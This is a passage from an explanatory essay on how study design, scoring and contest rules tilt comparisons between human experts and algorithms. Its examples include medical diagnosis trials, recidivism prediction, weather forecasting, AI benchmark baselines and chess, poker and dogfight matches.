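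### Averaging the expert and the algorithm

The simplest way to combine two predictions is to average them. If the algorithm's errors have variance a, the expert's have variance b, and the errors correlate r, the error variance of the average is

(a + b + 2r√(ab))/4

Suppose the algorithm's errors have a variance of 1 and the expert's have a variance of 2. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their two predictions has an error variance of 0.75, which is better than the algorithm's. If the errors correlate .50, the average has an error variance of 1.10, and the organization would do better to use the algorithm alone. A weighted average, like the one in the job applicant example, avoids this loss if there are enough past cases to estimate the right weights.

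Averaging requires the expert to give her opinion before she sees the algorithm's. It also prevents her from fully overruling the algorithm, which is a drawback in a true "broken-leg" case, where an unusual fact about the patient makes the algorithm's prediction wrong.

### Faster diagnoses

An algorithm can be worth using even if it doesn't make experts more accurate. In a 2026 randomized trial called ALLIANCE, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three difficult rheumatology cases taken from published reports. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a general-purpose type of AI model adapted for medicine and certified for sale in the European Union. The others could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

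MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians using diagnostic software listed the right disease first in 33.3 percent of cases, compared with 35.0 percent for physicians without it. The software alone also scored 33.3 percent. But the physicians who used it took 94 seconds per case, while those without it took 206.

Before getting any help, the group that later used the software scored 22.2 percent and the other group 23.3 percent, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). So the software did help, but no more than looking things up in the usual way. It also made the physicians overconfident. Their average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39 to 57 percent, but only a third of the diagnoses were right.

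Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists, and three cases are too few to show how accurate the software is in general. The results would probably differ for common diseases.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had a better result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. The students with the model took an average of 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other students. They may have spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions, while the physicians in the later trial may have accepted them quickly, but the two trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

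### What the averages show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. Martech Zone gives the shortfall as a Hedges' g of −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, but wrongly says the combination did worse than both. A radiologist who scores 70 percent alone and 75 percent with help from an AI that scores 80 percent would still count as a shortfall.

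When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. This makes sense if people follow good and bad advice to a similar extent. People who are less accurate than the AI will reject much of its good advice, whereas those who are more accurate can reject much of the bad.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same experiments, which came from 74 studies. In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session and never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the studies gave them this feedback. The estimates below compare people and AI working together with the better of the two working alone.

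| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Feedback seems to help people learn when to trust an AI, especially if the AI gives reasons they can check against the outcome. However, both positive figures could be due to chance. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

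### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters adjust computer forecasts every day and soon find out whether their changes were right, which is feedback that most of these experiments lacked. Novak and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, examined two decades of such changes at an American government center. In next-day forecasts of at least an inch of rain, the forecasters improved on two American computer models by 20 to 40 percent and on the leading European model by 5 to 15 percent. For temperature, their gains were generally large when they changed the computer's figure by 8°F or more.

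However, the forecasters did not beat the best available guidance, which combined many runs of the computer models and statistically corrected their usual errors. Much of the forecasters' skill may have come from knowing those errors. If a model always predicts temperatures that are too high in a certain valley, a forecaster who knows this can correct the prediction, but a formula fitted to a few years of records can make the same correction.

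These comparisons are too old to settle whether forecasters still add accuracy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI weather model operationally in 2025, and models of this kind learn directly from decades of past weather. Forecasters' margin over the raw models of the 2000s is weak evidence of how they would do against a well-corrected AI forecast. Their best chance is probably in forecasts for the next few hours, because they may have seen something on the radar that the latest model run did not include.

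### Which overrides are worth allowing

The most useful overrides come from experts who know relevant facts that the algorithm lacks and understand what they mean. The better bail judges seem to have had this kind of knowledge, as do some of the child welfare workers who decide which hotline calls need investigation. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which these workers were less likely to follow an algorithm when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. The difference may be that the hotline workers could check a score against what they knew about the family.

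Experience and confidence are poor guides to who should be allowed to overrule an algorithm. Years on the bench did not distinguish the better bail judges from the worse ones, and the confidence of physicians in the ALLIANCE trial grew much faster than their accuracy. How often someone overrides the algorithm is not much of a guide either, since good and bad bail judges overrode it about equally often.

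An organization could limit how many times experts may overrule the algorithm, so that they save their overrides for important cases. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out the best way to use a limited number of overrides. Suppose a caseworker who assigns housing has one override left and two decisions to make. Half of all decisions offer no gain from an override, and the others offer an average gain of 10. Saving the override is worth 5 on average, so she should use it now only if the gain is greater than 5. If most gains are small but a few are very large, she should be more patient.

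In the model, the caseworker can see how much good an override would do, but most of the bail judges apparently could not. A limit on overrides might still help with experts like them, simply because they would make fewer bad ones.

It would be better to give the power to overrule to people whose past overrides have worked out well, but identifying them takes a lot of data. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for most of the bail judges were too imprecise to show reliably whether a judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

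## How do a study's cases, conditions and scoring tilt the result?

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city lost to an algorithm and the judge in Wisconsin beat one, partly because only the first study compared judges and algorithm at the same release rate. Researchers have to make choices like this when they design a comparison, and they can often predict which side a choice will favor.

### Cases on paper

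Researchers usually reduce each case to facts that a rule can use, so that the expert and the rule get the same data. Robert Holt, a psychologist who disputed Meehl's conclusions for decades, objected that such tests handicap the clinician. Clinicians normally meet the patient and decide what to ask next. In many of the experiments, they got a file that somebody else had put together and had to predict something outside their usual work, such as college grades, while the formula did the job its designers had built it for.

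Grove and colleagues replied that study design made little difference to the results of their 136 studies. Most of those studies gave the clinicians more data than the formula used, and the clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a fuller file would have kept the clinicians from losing. But comparing studies can show a condition's effect only if that condition varies among them. If few of the 136 studies let clinicians work as they normally do, the collection can't show how well clinicians would have done under normal conditions. Holt's objection is strongest in medicine, where doctors who could examine their patients have mostly tied with the rules and sometimes beaten them.

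Paper cases can also make the task easier for people. Part of an expert's job is to ignore everything except the good predictors, and whoever reduces a case to a handful of them has already done that part. Two experiments on predicting crime help show how much difference this makes.

### Lay people against a risk score

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and criminal record. After each answer, participants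 learned whether they were right. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65 percent right.

The average participant was right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. Twenty participants judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67 percent of the time. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), a press release from the researchers' university, calls the majority vote's result statistically the same as COMPAS's. It also stresses that participants had seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS uses 137.

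The contrast between 7 facts and 137 probably exaggerates the program's advantage. Dressel and Farid found that a formula using only two facts, age and number of earlier convictions, did nearly as well as COMPAS. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues add that COMPAS collects many facts about people's changeable circumstances but uses relatively few of them in its risk score.

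Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom have spent their careers on risk assessment, argue that the experiment gave the participants an advantage over judges. The participants saw almost nothing but good predictors, while a judge has to find the useful facts in a thick file that may also cover the defendant's family, health and finances. The participants also learned the outcome after each of their 50 predictions, but judges rarely learn what became of the people they sentenced. Holsinger and colleagues are right that courts don't provide such feedback, but wrong to liken it to overfitting, the problem that cross-validation guards against, because the participants predicted each outcome before they learned it.

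Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested how much these conditions matter. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 Mechanical Turk participants, who judged either the same 1,000 Florida defendants or one of two other groups of offenders. The participants now gave probabilities, which Lin and colleagues converted to yes-or-no answers where necessary. Everyone read how common reoffending was in the group, but only a random subset got feedback after each answer. Lin and colleagues also fitted their own formula to the facts the participants saw. The hit rates for the Florida defendants were as follows.

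| Outcome | How common | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

For any new arrest, Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid, and removing the feedback lowered participants' accuracy by only two percentage points. For violent crime, it lowered accuracy by 23 points, to 60 percent, which means 400 errors per 1,000 predictions. Only about 110 of every 1,000 defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so at least 290 of those errors must have been false alarms. The participants had read that violent crime was rare, but they allowed for this properly only after feedback showed them case after case without a violent arrest.

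Predicting that nobody would be violent would also have been right 89 percent of the time, so these hit rates can't show whether COMPAS was better than people at telling which defendants were dangerous.

To test whether people or algorithms ranked offenders better, Lin and colleagues used the other two groups, which had scores on the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a standard risk assessment. Some participants saw only an offender's age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw age and sex followed by a sentence on each of ten topics, such as employment and drinking. With the short descriptions, people without feedback ranked the offenders about as well as the fitted formula did, but the long descriptions improved the formula's rankings and hardly improved theirs.

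In one of these groups, 9 percent of the offenders went back to prison or jail. The half that participants with the long descriptions rated as riskiest contained 58 percent of those who returned, not much better than the 50 percent expected from a random half. The riskiest half contained 74 percent according to the LSI-R and 80 percent according to the fitted formula. In the other group, where 29 percent were arrested again, the three figures were closer together, at 57, 62 and 66 percent.

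Feedback therefore favors people, mainly by teaching them how common the outcome is, so it matters most when the outcome is rare. Extra facts favored the algorithm here, even though all of them were relevant. A real file also contains irrelevant facts, which would probably make the task even harder for people. This is the opposite of what Holt's objection implies, but neither experiment tested judges or probation officers, who might get more out of a long file. Scientific American reports that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

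### The mix of cases

The winner can also depend on how common the outcome is, even if neither side's skill changes. Suppose an expert has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, while an algorithm has 0.9 and 0.8. If 5 percent of cases are positive, the expert's hit rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.9, or 89.5 percent. The same calculation gives the following hit rates for other percentages of positive cases.

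| Share of positive cases | Expert | Algorithm | Answering "no" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 88% | 20% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 80.5% | 95% |

If p is the share of positive cases, the expert's lead is 0.1 × (1 − 2p), so she is ahead whenever fewer than half the cases are positive. Researchers often use about equal numbers of positive and negative cases, because otherwise they would need a great many cases to get enough positive ones. The expert and the algorithm then tie, but the expert would do better at a hospital where only 5 percent of patients had the disease. Someone who looked only at the share of correct diagnoses there might conclude that the best policy is never to diagnose the disease, since that would be right for 95 percent of patients.

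The calculation assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix changes, but they depend on which positive and negative cases the researchers choose. The patients in Meehl's MMPI study all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Leaving out the doubtful patients probably made both the psychologists and the formula look more accurate than they would be on an ordinary ward, and it is hard to say which gained more. Choosing strange and difficult cases is more likely to favor the expert over a short rule, because the right answer in such cases often depends on facts the rule leaves out.

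Experts also score better if they can choose which cases to judge. In Burgess's 1928 parole study, according to Grove and Meehl, the prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally of factors at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. However, the psychiatrists made no prediction for a sizable fraction of the men, while the tally covered everyone. Suppose both methods are right in 80 percent of 60 easy cases and 55 percent of 40 hard ones. The tally is right in 48 + 22 = 70 of the 100 cases. A psychiatrist who judges only the easy cases is right 80 percent of the time, even though he predicts no better than the tally.

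### What counts as the right answer

Many studies use records in which earlier decisions determined which outcomes could be observed. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan, and a court never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call the outcomes in such records selective labels.

Selective labels can favor either side, depending on how researchers handle the missing outcomes. Suppose an algorithm labels 100 defendants high-risk, and 60 of them would commit a crime if released. A perceptive judge detains 50 of the 100, including 40 of the dangerous ones, so 20 of the 50 she releases commit a crime. A researcher who checks only the released defendants will find that 40 percent of the algorithm's warnings were right. The true figure is 60 percent, but the judge detained most of the people the algorithm was right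 about.

Another researcher might assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. The researcher would then count 20 of the 50 detained people as dangerous, when 40 were. This makes the judge look worse than she is, because the assumption rules out side information. The study of bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city avoided both errors by using the near-random assignment of defendants to strict and lenient judges.

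Sometimes the outcome is known for everyone but is only a proxy for what people want to predict. Courts care about new crimes but have records only of new arrests. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, researchers fitted risk models to the later arrests of people charged in 25,918 felony cases in a large American county. They had to simulate actual offending to test the models against it, because nobody can observe all the crimes people commit.

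Scoring predictions against a proxy, such as arrests in place of crimes, tends to favor an algorithm that learned from the same proxy. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 former prisoners, and 70 in each commit new crimes. The police arrest 60 of the 70 in the heavily patrolled neighborhood but only 30 in the other. An algorithm built from arrest records predicts that everyone in the first neighborhood will reoffend and nobody in the second will. An expert who knows about the patrols predicts that everyone in both will. If researchers count arrests, the algorithm is right in 65 percent of cases and the expert in 45 percent. If they could count crimes, the expert would be right in 70 percent and the algorithm in 50 percent.

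When no later event can show who was right, researchers often treat an expert panel's opinion as the truth. This tends to favor the experts being tested, because they may share the panel's mistakes. Suppose a panel is wrong about 10 of 100 X-rays. A radiologist who makes the same 10 mistakes and 5 of her own will agree with the panel on 95 images, although she is right about only 85. A perfect algorithm would agree with the panel on only 90. But an algorithm trained on the opinions of similar radiologists would benefit in the same way she does, because it would have learned many of the same mistakes.

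A panel's verdict is most useful when its members have information that neither the experts nor the algorithm had, such as a biopsy or a later scan. They also shouldn't know what either side predicted.

### Who represents the experts

Dressel and Farid's experiment can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether participants are scored individually or by majority vote. The average participant did worse than COMPAS, a difference that Holsinger and colleagues stress was statistically significant. The majority vote of 20 participants did slightly better than COMPAS, though not significantly. The individual score is more relevant to most courtrooms, because a defendant normally faces one judge. The majority vote would be more relevant to a parole board, but few boards have 20 members who vote without discussing the case.

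The gain from voting was small because the participants tended to make the same mistakes. If 20 people are each right 62 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 86 percent of the time, counting each tie as half a correct answer. The participants' majority was right only 67 percent of the time. People who all see the same few facts will mostly be wrong about the same defendants, such as a young man with a long record who never gets into trouble again.

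Comparing an algorithm with the best expert is usually unfair to the algorithm. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reports that individual participants ranged from 38 to 80 percent correct. Each person judged only 50 defendants, so even if all 400 participants had a true accuracy of 62 percent, about two would be expected to score 80 percent or more by luck. Only testing the top scorers on new cases would show whether their scores, which look far better than COMPAS's, reflect real skill.

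Researchers also choose which algorithm to compare with the experts. In Grove and Meehl's collection, formulas with fitted weights did better than plain sums, so a study that tests only a plain sum favors the expert. Lin and colleagues' formula did better than COMPAS at predicting new arrests, which suggests that Dressel and Farid's participants had matched a rather weak algorithm. However, a formula fitted to records from the same county as the test cases has an advantage over a program bought from elsewhere.

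### How to score the answers

Bansak reanalyzed the same experiment using probabilities. He treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new crime as the group's risk estimate, and compared it with the estimates of two models he fitted to the seven facts. The models were better calibrated. The group's estimates were too often close to 0 or 100 percent.

Calibration matters to a court choosing among options such as release, supervision and detention, because the court needs to know whether a defendant's risk is 55 percent or 95 percent. A hit rate counts both estimates as the same prediction, while a score such as the average squared error distinguishes them. If the true risk is 60 percent, an estimate of 60 percent has an expected squared error of 0.24, and an estimate of 95 percent has one of about 0.36.

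This scoring may be unfair to the participants, however, because Dressel and Farid asked them only for a yes or no. If 20 people each think a defendant has a 65 percent chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer yes, and Bansak's method turns their opinion into a risk of 100 percent. Some of the group's apparent overconfidence must come from this conversion. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for probabilities and paying participants more for smaller squared errors, so they earned the most, on average, by giving their honest estimates.

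How researchers allow for luck can also decide whether a result counts as a tie. Bansak first tested his models on many random samples of 1,000 defendants. The group's hit rate of 67 percent fell within the range of the models' results, so there was no clear winner. He then used only the 1,000 defendants the participants had judged and varied just the cases used to build the models. This time the group's hit rate fell below the models' range. The second method is a better test of who did better on these defendants, because both sides face the same easy and hard cases, but it is weaker evidence of how they would compare on others.

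Statistical errors can also make one side appear to win. Grove and Meehl mention a 1953 study that Meehl's book had counted as a win for the clinicians. Another psychologist later pointed out that the study's test statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a draw.

Which method is better can also depend on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so a hospital and a company filtering spam could reasonably choose differently from the same figures. In the example with 5 percent positive cases, 50 of every 1,000 cases are positive. The expert misses 10 of them and raises 95 false alarms, while the algorithm misses 5 and raises 190. The expert makes fewer errors in total, 105 against 195. But the algorithm raises 19 extra false alarms for each extra case it detects, so it is the better choice if a missed case is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. When half the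 cases are positive, the algorithm is the better choice if a missed case is even slightly worse than a false alarm.

### Human baselines for AI models

Tests of AI models often compare a model's score with a human baseline, the measured performance of people. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed how researchers produce these baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites the review for several widespread faults, including small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no indication of how uncertain the scores are.

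Many reports omit the details a reader would need to notice such faults. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on tests for models that answer questions about images and video. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the participants, and only one gave their screen resolution. If a person saw a small picture for five seconds and the model received the full image, the human baseline will be too low.

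*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology. A developer that uses a human baseline must at least report the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time allowed, and the resources they could use, such as the internet. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited and motivated participants, how long they spent on a typical question, how uncertain their scores are, and how their test differed from the model's. For example, participants may have answered only the questions in their own specialty, which would raise their scores.

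McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented baseline. Fifteen experts with doctorates have eight hours and internet access but no AI tools, and earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. They average 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3 percent. A model that scored 70 percent on the same test would not clearly be better than these experts, because its score falls within that interval. Rushed or bored experts would score lower, which would make the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is.

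The standard covers reporting, not test quality, so a developer could meet it by openly describing a poor baseline. Even so, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 reports from three leading AI developers with the standard and found that none contained all the recommended details and that many were given inconsistently.

Even a well-reported study has to choose which humans to compare with the algorithm. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. This suits the paper's aim of measuring how close AI comes to the full range of human abilities. But it would be a very low bar for a system that reads X-rays, since most adults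 can't read them.

Romero and colleagues propose replacing the single baseline with a scale based on how many people in the world could answer each question. On a base-10 scale, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2, and one that only one in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they use a language model to estimate the figures from the results of narrower groups. The scale makes clear what "human level" means, but its accuracy depends on those estimates.

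### A test closer to practice

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an algorithm should decide which patients with chest pain to admit. A realistic test would include every such patient who arrived over several months, not just the clear or interesting cases. The doctors who normally do this work would examine the patients with their usual tools and time, whereas some recent tests of medical AI have restricted what doctors could do. Each doctor would write down the chance of a heart attack before seeing the algorithm's estimate. Nurses would enter the algorithm's data as they normally do, with occasional gaps and typing errors.

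Before the first patient arrived, the hospital would choose the algorithm, its cutoff, and how many needless admissions it would accept to catch one more heart attack. After 30 days, someone who didn't know the predictions would find out what had happened to every patient, including those sent home. The report would give each doctor's results as well as the average.

In this test, the doctors have more information than the algorithm. The hospital could use the result to decide which to rely on, but not to learn whether doctors are better or worse at combining the same facts. To learn that, it could have other doctors judge the same patients from the algorithm's data alone. If the doctors at the bedside did much better than those with only the data, that would support Holt's complaint about paper cases, at least for chest pain.

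If doctors will see the algorithm's advice in practice, the hospital should also test them with it. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate people and AI working together much more often. They would use cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening, simulated people while developers improve the design, and real participants mainly for systems nearly ready for use. Burnell and colleagues also consider it essential to test a system in the work it will do, however well it scores on general tests.

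The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. If 5 percent of patients are having heart attacks, a test with 1,000 patients will include only about 50 cases. A doctor who detects 80 percent of them and an algorithm that detects 90 percent would differ by five patients, which could easily be luck. To be reasonably sure of the difference, the hospital would need to test several thousand patients and follow up all of them. A researcher with a small budget can collect 50 cases much faster by taking 100 old files, half of them from patients who had a heart attack.

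## How do the rules of a contest affect who wins?

Match rules can favor one side, much as the choice of cases can in a study of prediction. In chess and Go, both players see the same board and neither has private information about the position, so advantages such as more time, better preparation or a copy of the opponent are easy to see.

Programs are now far stronger than the best people at chess and poker, and at Go too unless someone exploits a particular weakness. But the arguments over the rules of those earlier matches still help to explain what a contest between an expert and an algorithm can show.

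### Chess with and without a copy of the program

In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in New York against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He had won a match against an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. The developers' paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that they then redesigned how the machine evaluated positions, partly to fix problems they had seen in that match. *Do not pass Go* (David Levy, Mail & Guardian, 2002) reports that Kasparov saw no games by the new version before the 1997 match, so he could not prepare in the same way.

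In a talk summarized in Price's *Deep Blue* (1998), Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's developers, defended keeping its training games secret, arguing that no contender for the world title would hand over training games either. But a human contender has a public record of recent games, and the new Deep Blue had none. Price also pointed out that the team had built the machine's prepared openings around Kasparov's own games.

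Under the rules of Kasparov's match against IBM, reproduced in *A Blast from the past* (Yergin, 2005), IBM could replace any of the hardware or software during play as long as it was not Kasparov's turn. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes the format as a machine and a team of humans against one human.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and sixth, and drew the other three. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, point out that he resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. They thought he had played better chess overall but prepared badly, because he refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much stronger than commercial programs. Seeing a few of its recent games might have changed his mind. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, Kasparov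 asked for a new match of ten games with an independent organizer, and for the records of ten such games beforehand, but IBM never played him again.

Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, got much better terms for his two matches against Deep Fritz, a version of a commercial program.

| | Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Fritz, 2002 | Deep Fritz, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Computer won 3.5–2.5 | 4–4 | Computer won 4–2 |
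| What the champion had beforehand | No games by the new version | A copy of the program | A copy of the final version, eight weeks ahead |
| Changes to the program | Allowed, even during games | Code frozen, choice of openings adjustable | Bug fixes and small changes to openings |
| Champion could pause a long game overnight | No | Yes, from move 56 | Yes, after 56 moves or six hours |

Accounts differ on how long Kramnik had Fritz before the 2002 match. Levy writes in the Mail & Guardian that the program was frozen several months in advance, but a news report reposted in *BRAINS IN BAHRAIN* (Babcock, 2002) gives him two weeks with the new software. Both could be true if he had an earlier version first. The organizers had sent his team a copy in August 2001, before they postponed the match by a year. Levy adds that Kramnik could train on the same eight-processor hardware and, if he paused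 a game, use Fritz to analyze the position overnight.

Kramnik won two of the first four games by steering Fritz into simplified positions, which it played badly. ChessBase, the company that sells Fritz, reports that its team then studied these weaknesses and gave the program openings that kept the queens on the board. Kramnik lost the next two games, one through a blunder and one by resigning in a position he could have defended. Having a copy of the program had probably helped him at first, but he couldn't use it to predict which openings the team would choose next.

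In 2006 Kramnik had even more help. Under the rules in ChessPro's *Kramnik*, he could watch a screen showing Fritz's prepared opening moves and how strongly the program favored each one. If a game came down to five pieces or fewer, the operator had to tell him whether the position was a theoretical win or draw. He still lost two games and won none. The Chess Programming Wiki says he overlooked a checkmate in one move in one of the losses. He probably didn't lack motivation, because ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* reports that a win would have doubled his $500,000 fee.

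The three matches can't show how much having a copy of the program helps the human player, because the players, programs and years also differed. But the 2006 result is better evidence of a computer's strength than the 1997 one, because the champion lost in 2006 even though the rules favored him. Even if he had drawn the game that ended in checkmate, he would have lost the match 3.5–2.5.

Today an ordinary computer can run chess programs much stronger than Deep Blue. Grandmasters who play the best of these programs usually get a handicap, such as an extra knight.

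### How much can six games show?

Suppose two players are equally good, and each game has a 50 percent chance of a draw and a 25 percent chance of a win for either side. Over six games, a given player will finish ahead 39 percent of the time and win by at least 4–2 19 percent of the time. Scores like Deep Blue's and Fritz's would not be surprising between equally good players.

Now suppose one player really is better and wins 30 percent of the games, draws 50 percent and loses 20 percent.

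| Length of match | Better player wins | Tie | Better player loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 games | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| 24 games | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| 100 games | 91% | 2% | 7% |

World championship matches often used to have 24 games, and even at that length more than a quarter of matches would end without the better player winning. Six games are enough to identify the better player only if the gap in skill is large.

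The table also assumes that each game is independent of the last. Kasparov said after the 1997 match that the second game had left a scar and spoiled his concentration in later games. If one defeat makes the next more likely, six games provide even less evidence than the calculation suggests.

A larger event gave clearer evidence. *kramnik deep fritz starts today* reports that computers beat a team of grandmasters 8.5–3.5 in Bilbao, Spain, in 2004. Under the same assumptions about equal players, a given side would score at least 8.5 points in 12 games only about 3 percent of the time.

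### Mirrored hands in poker

Luck matters more in poker than in chess, which has no dice or hidden cards. A weak poker player can win all evening with good cards, so a fair contest needs either a huge number of hands or some way to cancel the luck of the deal. The organizers of a 2017 poker match in Pittsburgh used both methods.

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days. The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two hidden cards and can bet any amount up to everything they have on the table. The organizers split the professionals into pairs, and both members of a pair played the same deals against Libratus in separate rooms, with the human's and Libratus's cards swapped in one of the rooms.

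Say Libratus has two aces at one table and wins 3,000 chips from a professional with two kings. At the other table, the professional has the aces and wins only 1,800 chips from Libratus. The aces won both times, but Libratus is 1,200 chips ahead because it won more with the good cards and lost less with the bad ones. If s is the program's advantage in skill, L the luck of the deal, and e₁ and e₂ all other luck, the program's total from both tables is

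(s + L + e₁) + (s − L + e₂) = 2s + e₁ + e₂

In practice, the luck of the deal only partly cancels out, because the two professionals may bet differently with the same cards, and one may fold before the lucky card appears.

Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or about 14.7 per hand, a small margin in a game where a player can lose 20,000 in a single hand. Suppose the result of a hand has a standard deviation of 2,000 chips. The average over 120,000 hands would then have a standard error of 2,000/√120,000, or about 5.8 chips. If the deal accounts for three-quarters of the variance, mirroring halves this error to about 2.9 chips. Without mirrored hands, the organizers would have needed four times as many hands to reach the same precision.

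Both sides could also adapt during the match. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and looked for weaknesses in Libratus, while a supercomputer worked overnight to repair the ones they had been exploiting. The match therefore tested Libratus with its nightly repairs, and a version without them might have done worse by the third week.

Another program from Carnegie Mellon beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Computers can now beat any human player, and online poker sites treat using them as cheating.

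### Dogfights with exact positions

In air combat, the contestants may not see the same thing. In 2020, the American military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated close-range duels between two F-16 fighter jets. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the competing teams, describes eight finalists whose programs ranged from hand-written rules to systems that learned entirely by practice. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

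The simulator gave the program the exact position and movement of both aircraft. The pilot wore a virtual reality headset and had to judge the opponent's distance, direction and speed by eye. At a range of 1,000 meters, a one-degree error in direction moves the aiming point about 17 meters, more than the length of an F-16. The program therefore had information that the pilot lacked, whereas in most comparisons between doctors and rules, the doctor has the extra information.

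The simulation also removed the danger. The program made head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in training flights because the aircraft might collide. A pilot who has followed those rules for years has had little practice against such attacks. A pilot in a simulator also can't feel the forces of a turn, but doesn't get exhausted by them either.

The 5–0 score is therefore good evidence that the program flew better in that simulator, but we can't tell how much its tactics contributed, because it also had perfect knowledge of where everything was. A fairer test of tactics would have given the program estimates with realistic errors, or shown the pilot the exact figures in a form he could use at speed.

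DARPA later moved to real aircraft. Computer programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. The flights showed that a program could maneuver a real jet close to another within safety limits, which the simulation could not show. DARPA did not say who won, so the simulated 5–0 remains the best-known score.

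### Playing the same program again and again

A single match shows how well a player does against an unfamiliar opponent, but someone who can play the same program thousands of times may find a weakness that no single match would reveal.

Programs overtook the best humans at Go, a game in which players surround territory and capture stones on a large grid, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could also consult to predict the copy's replies.

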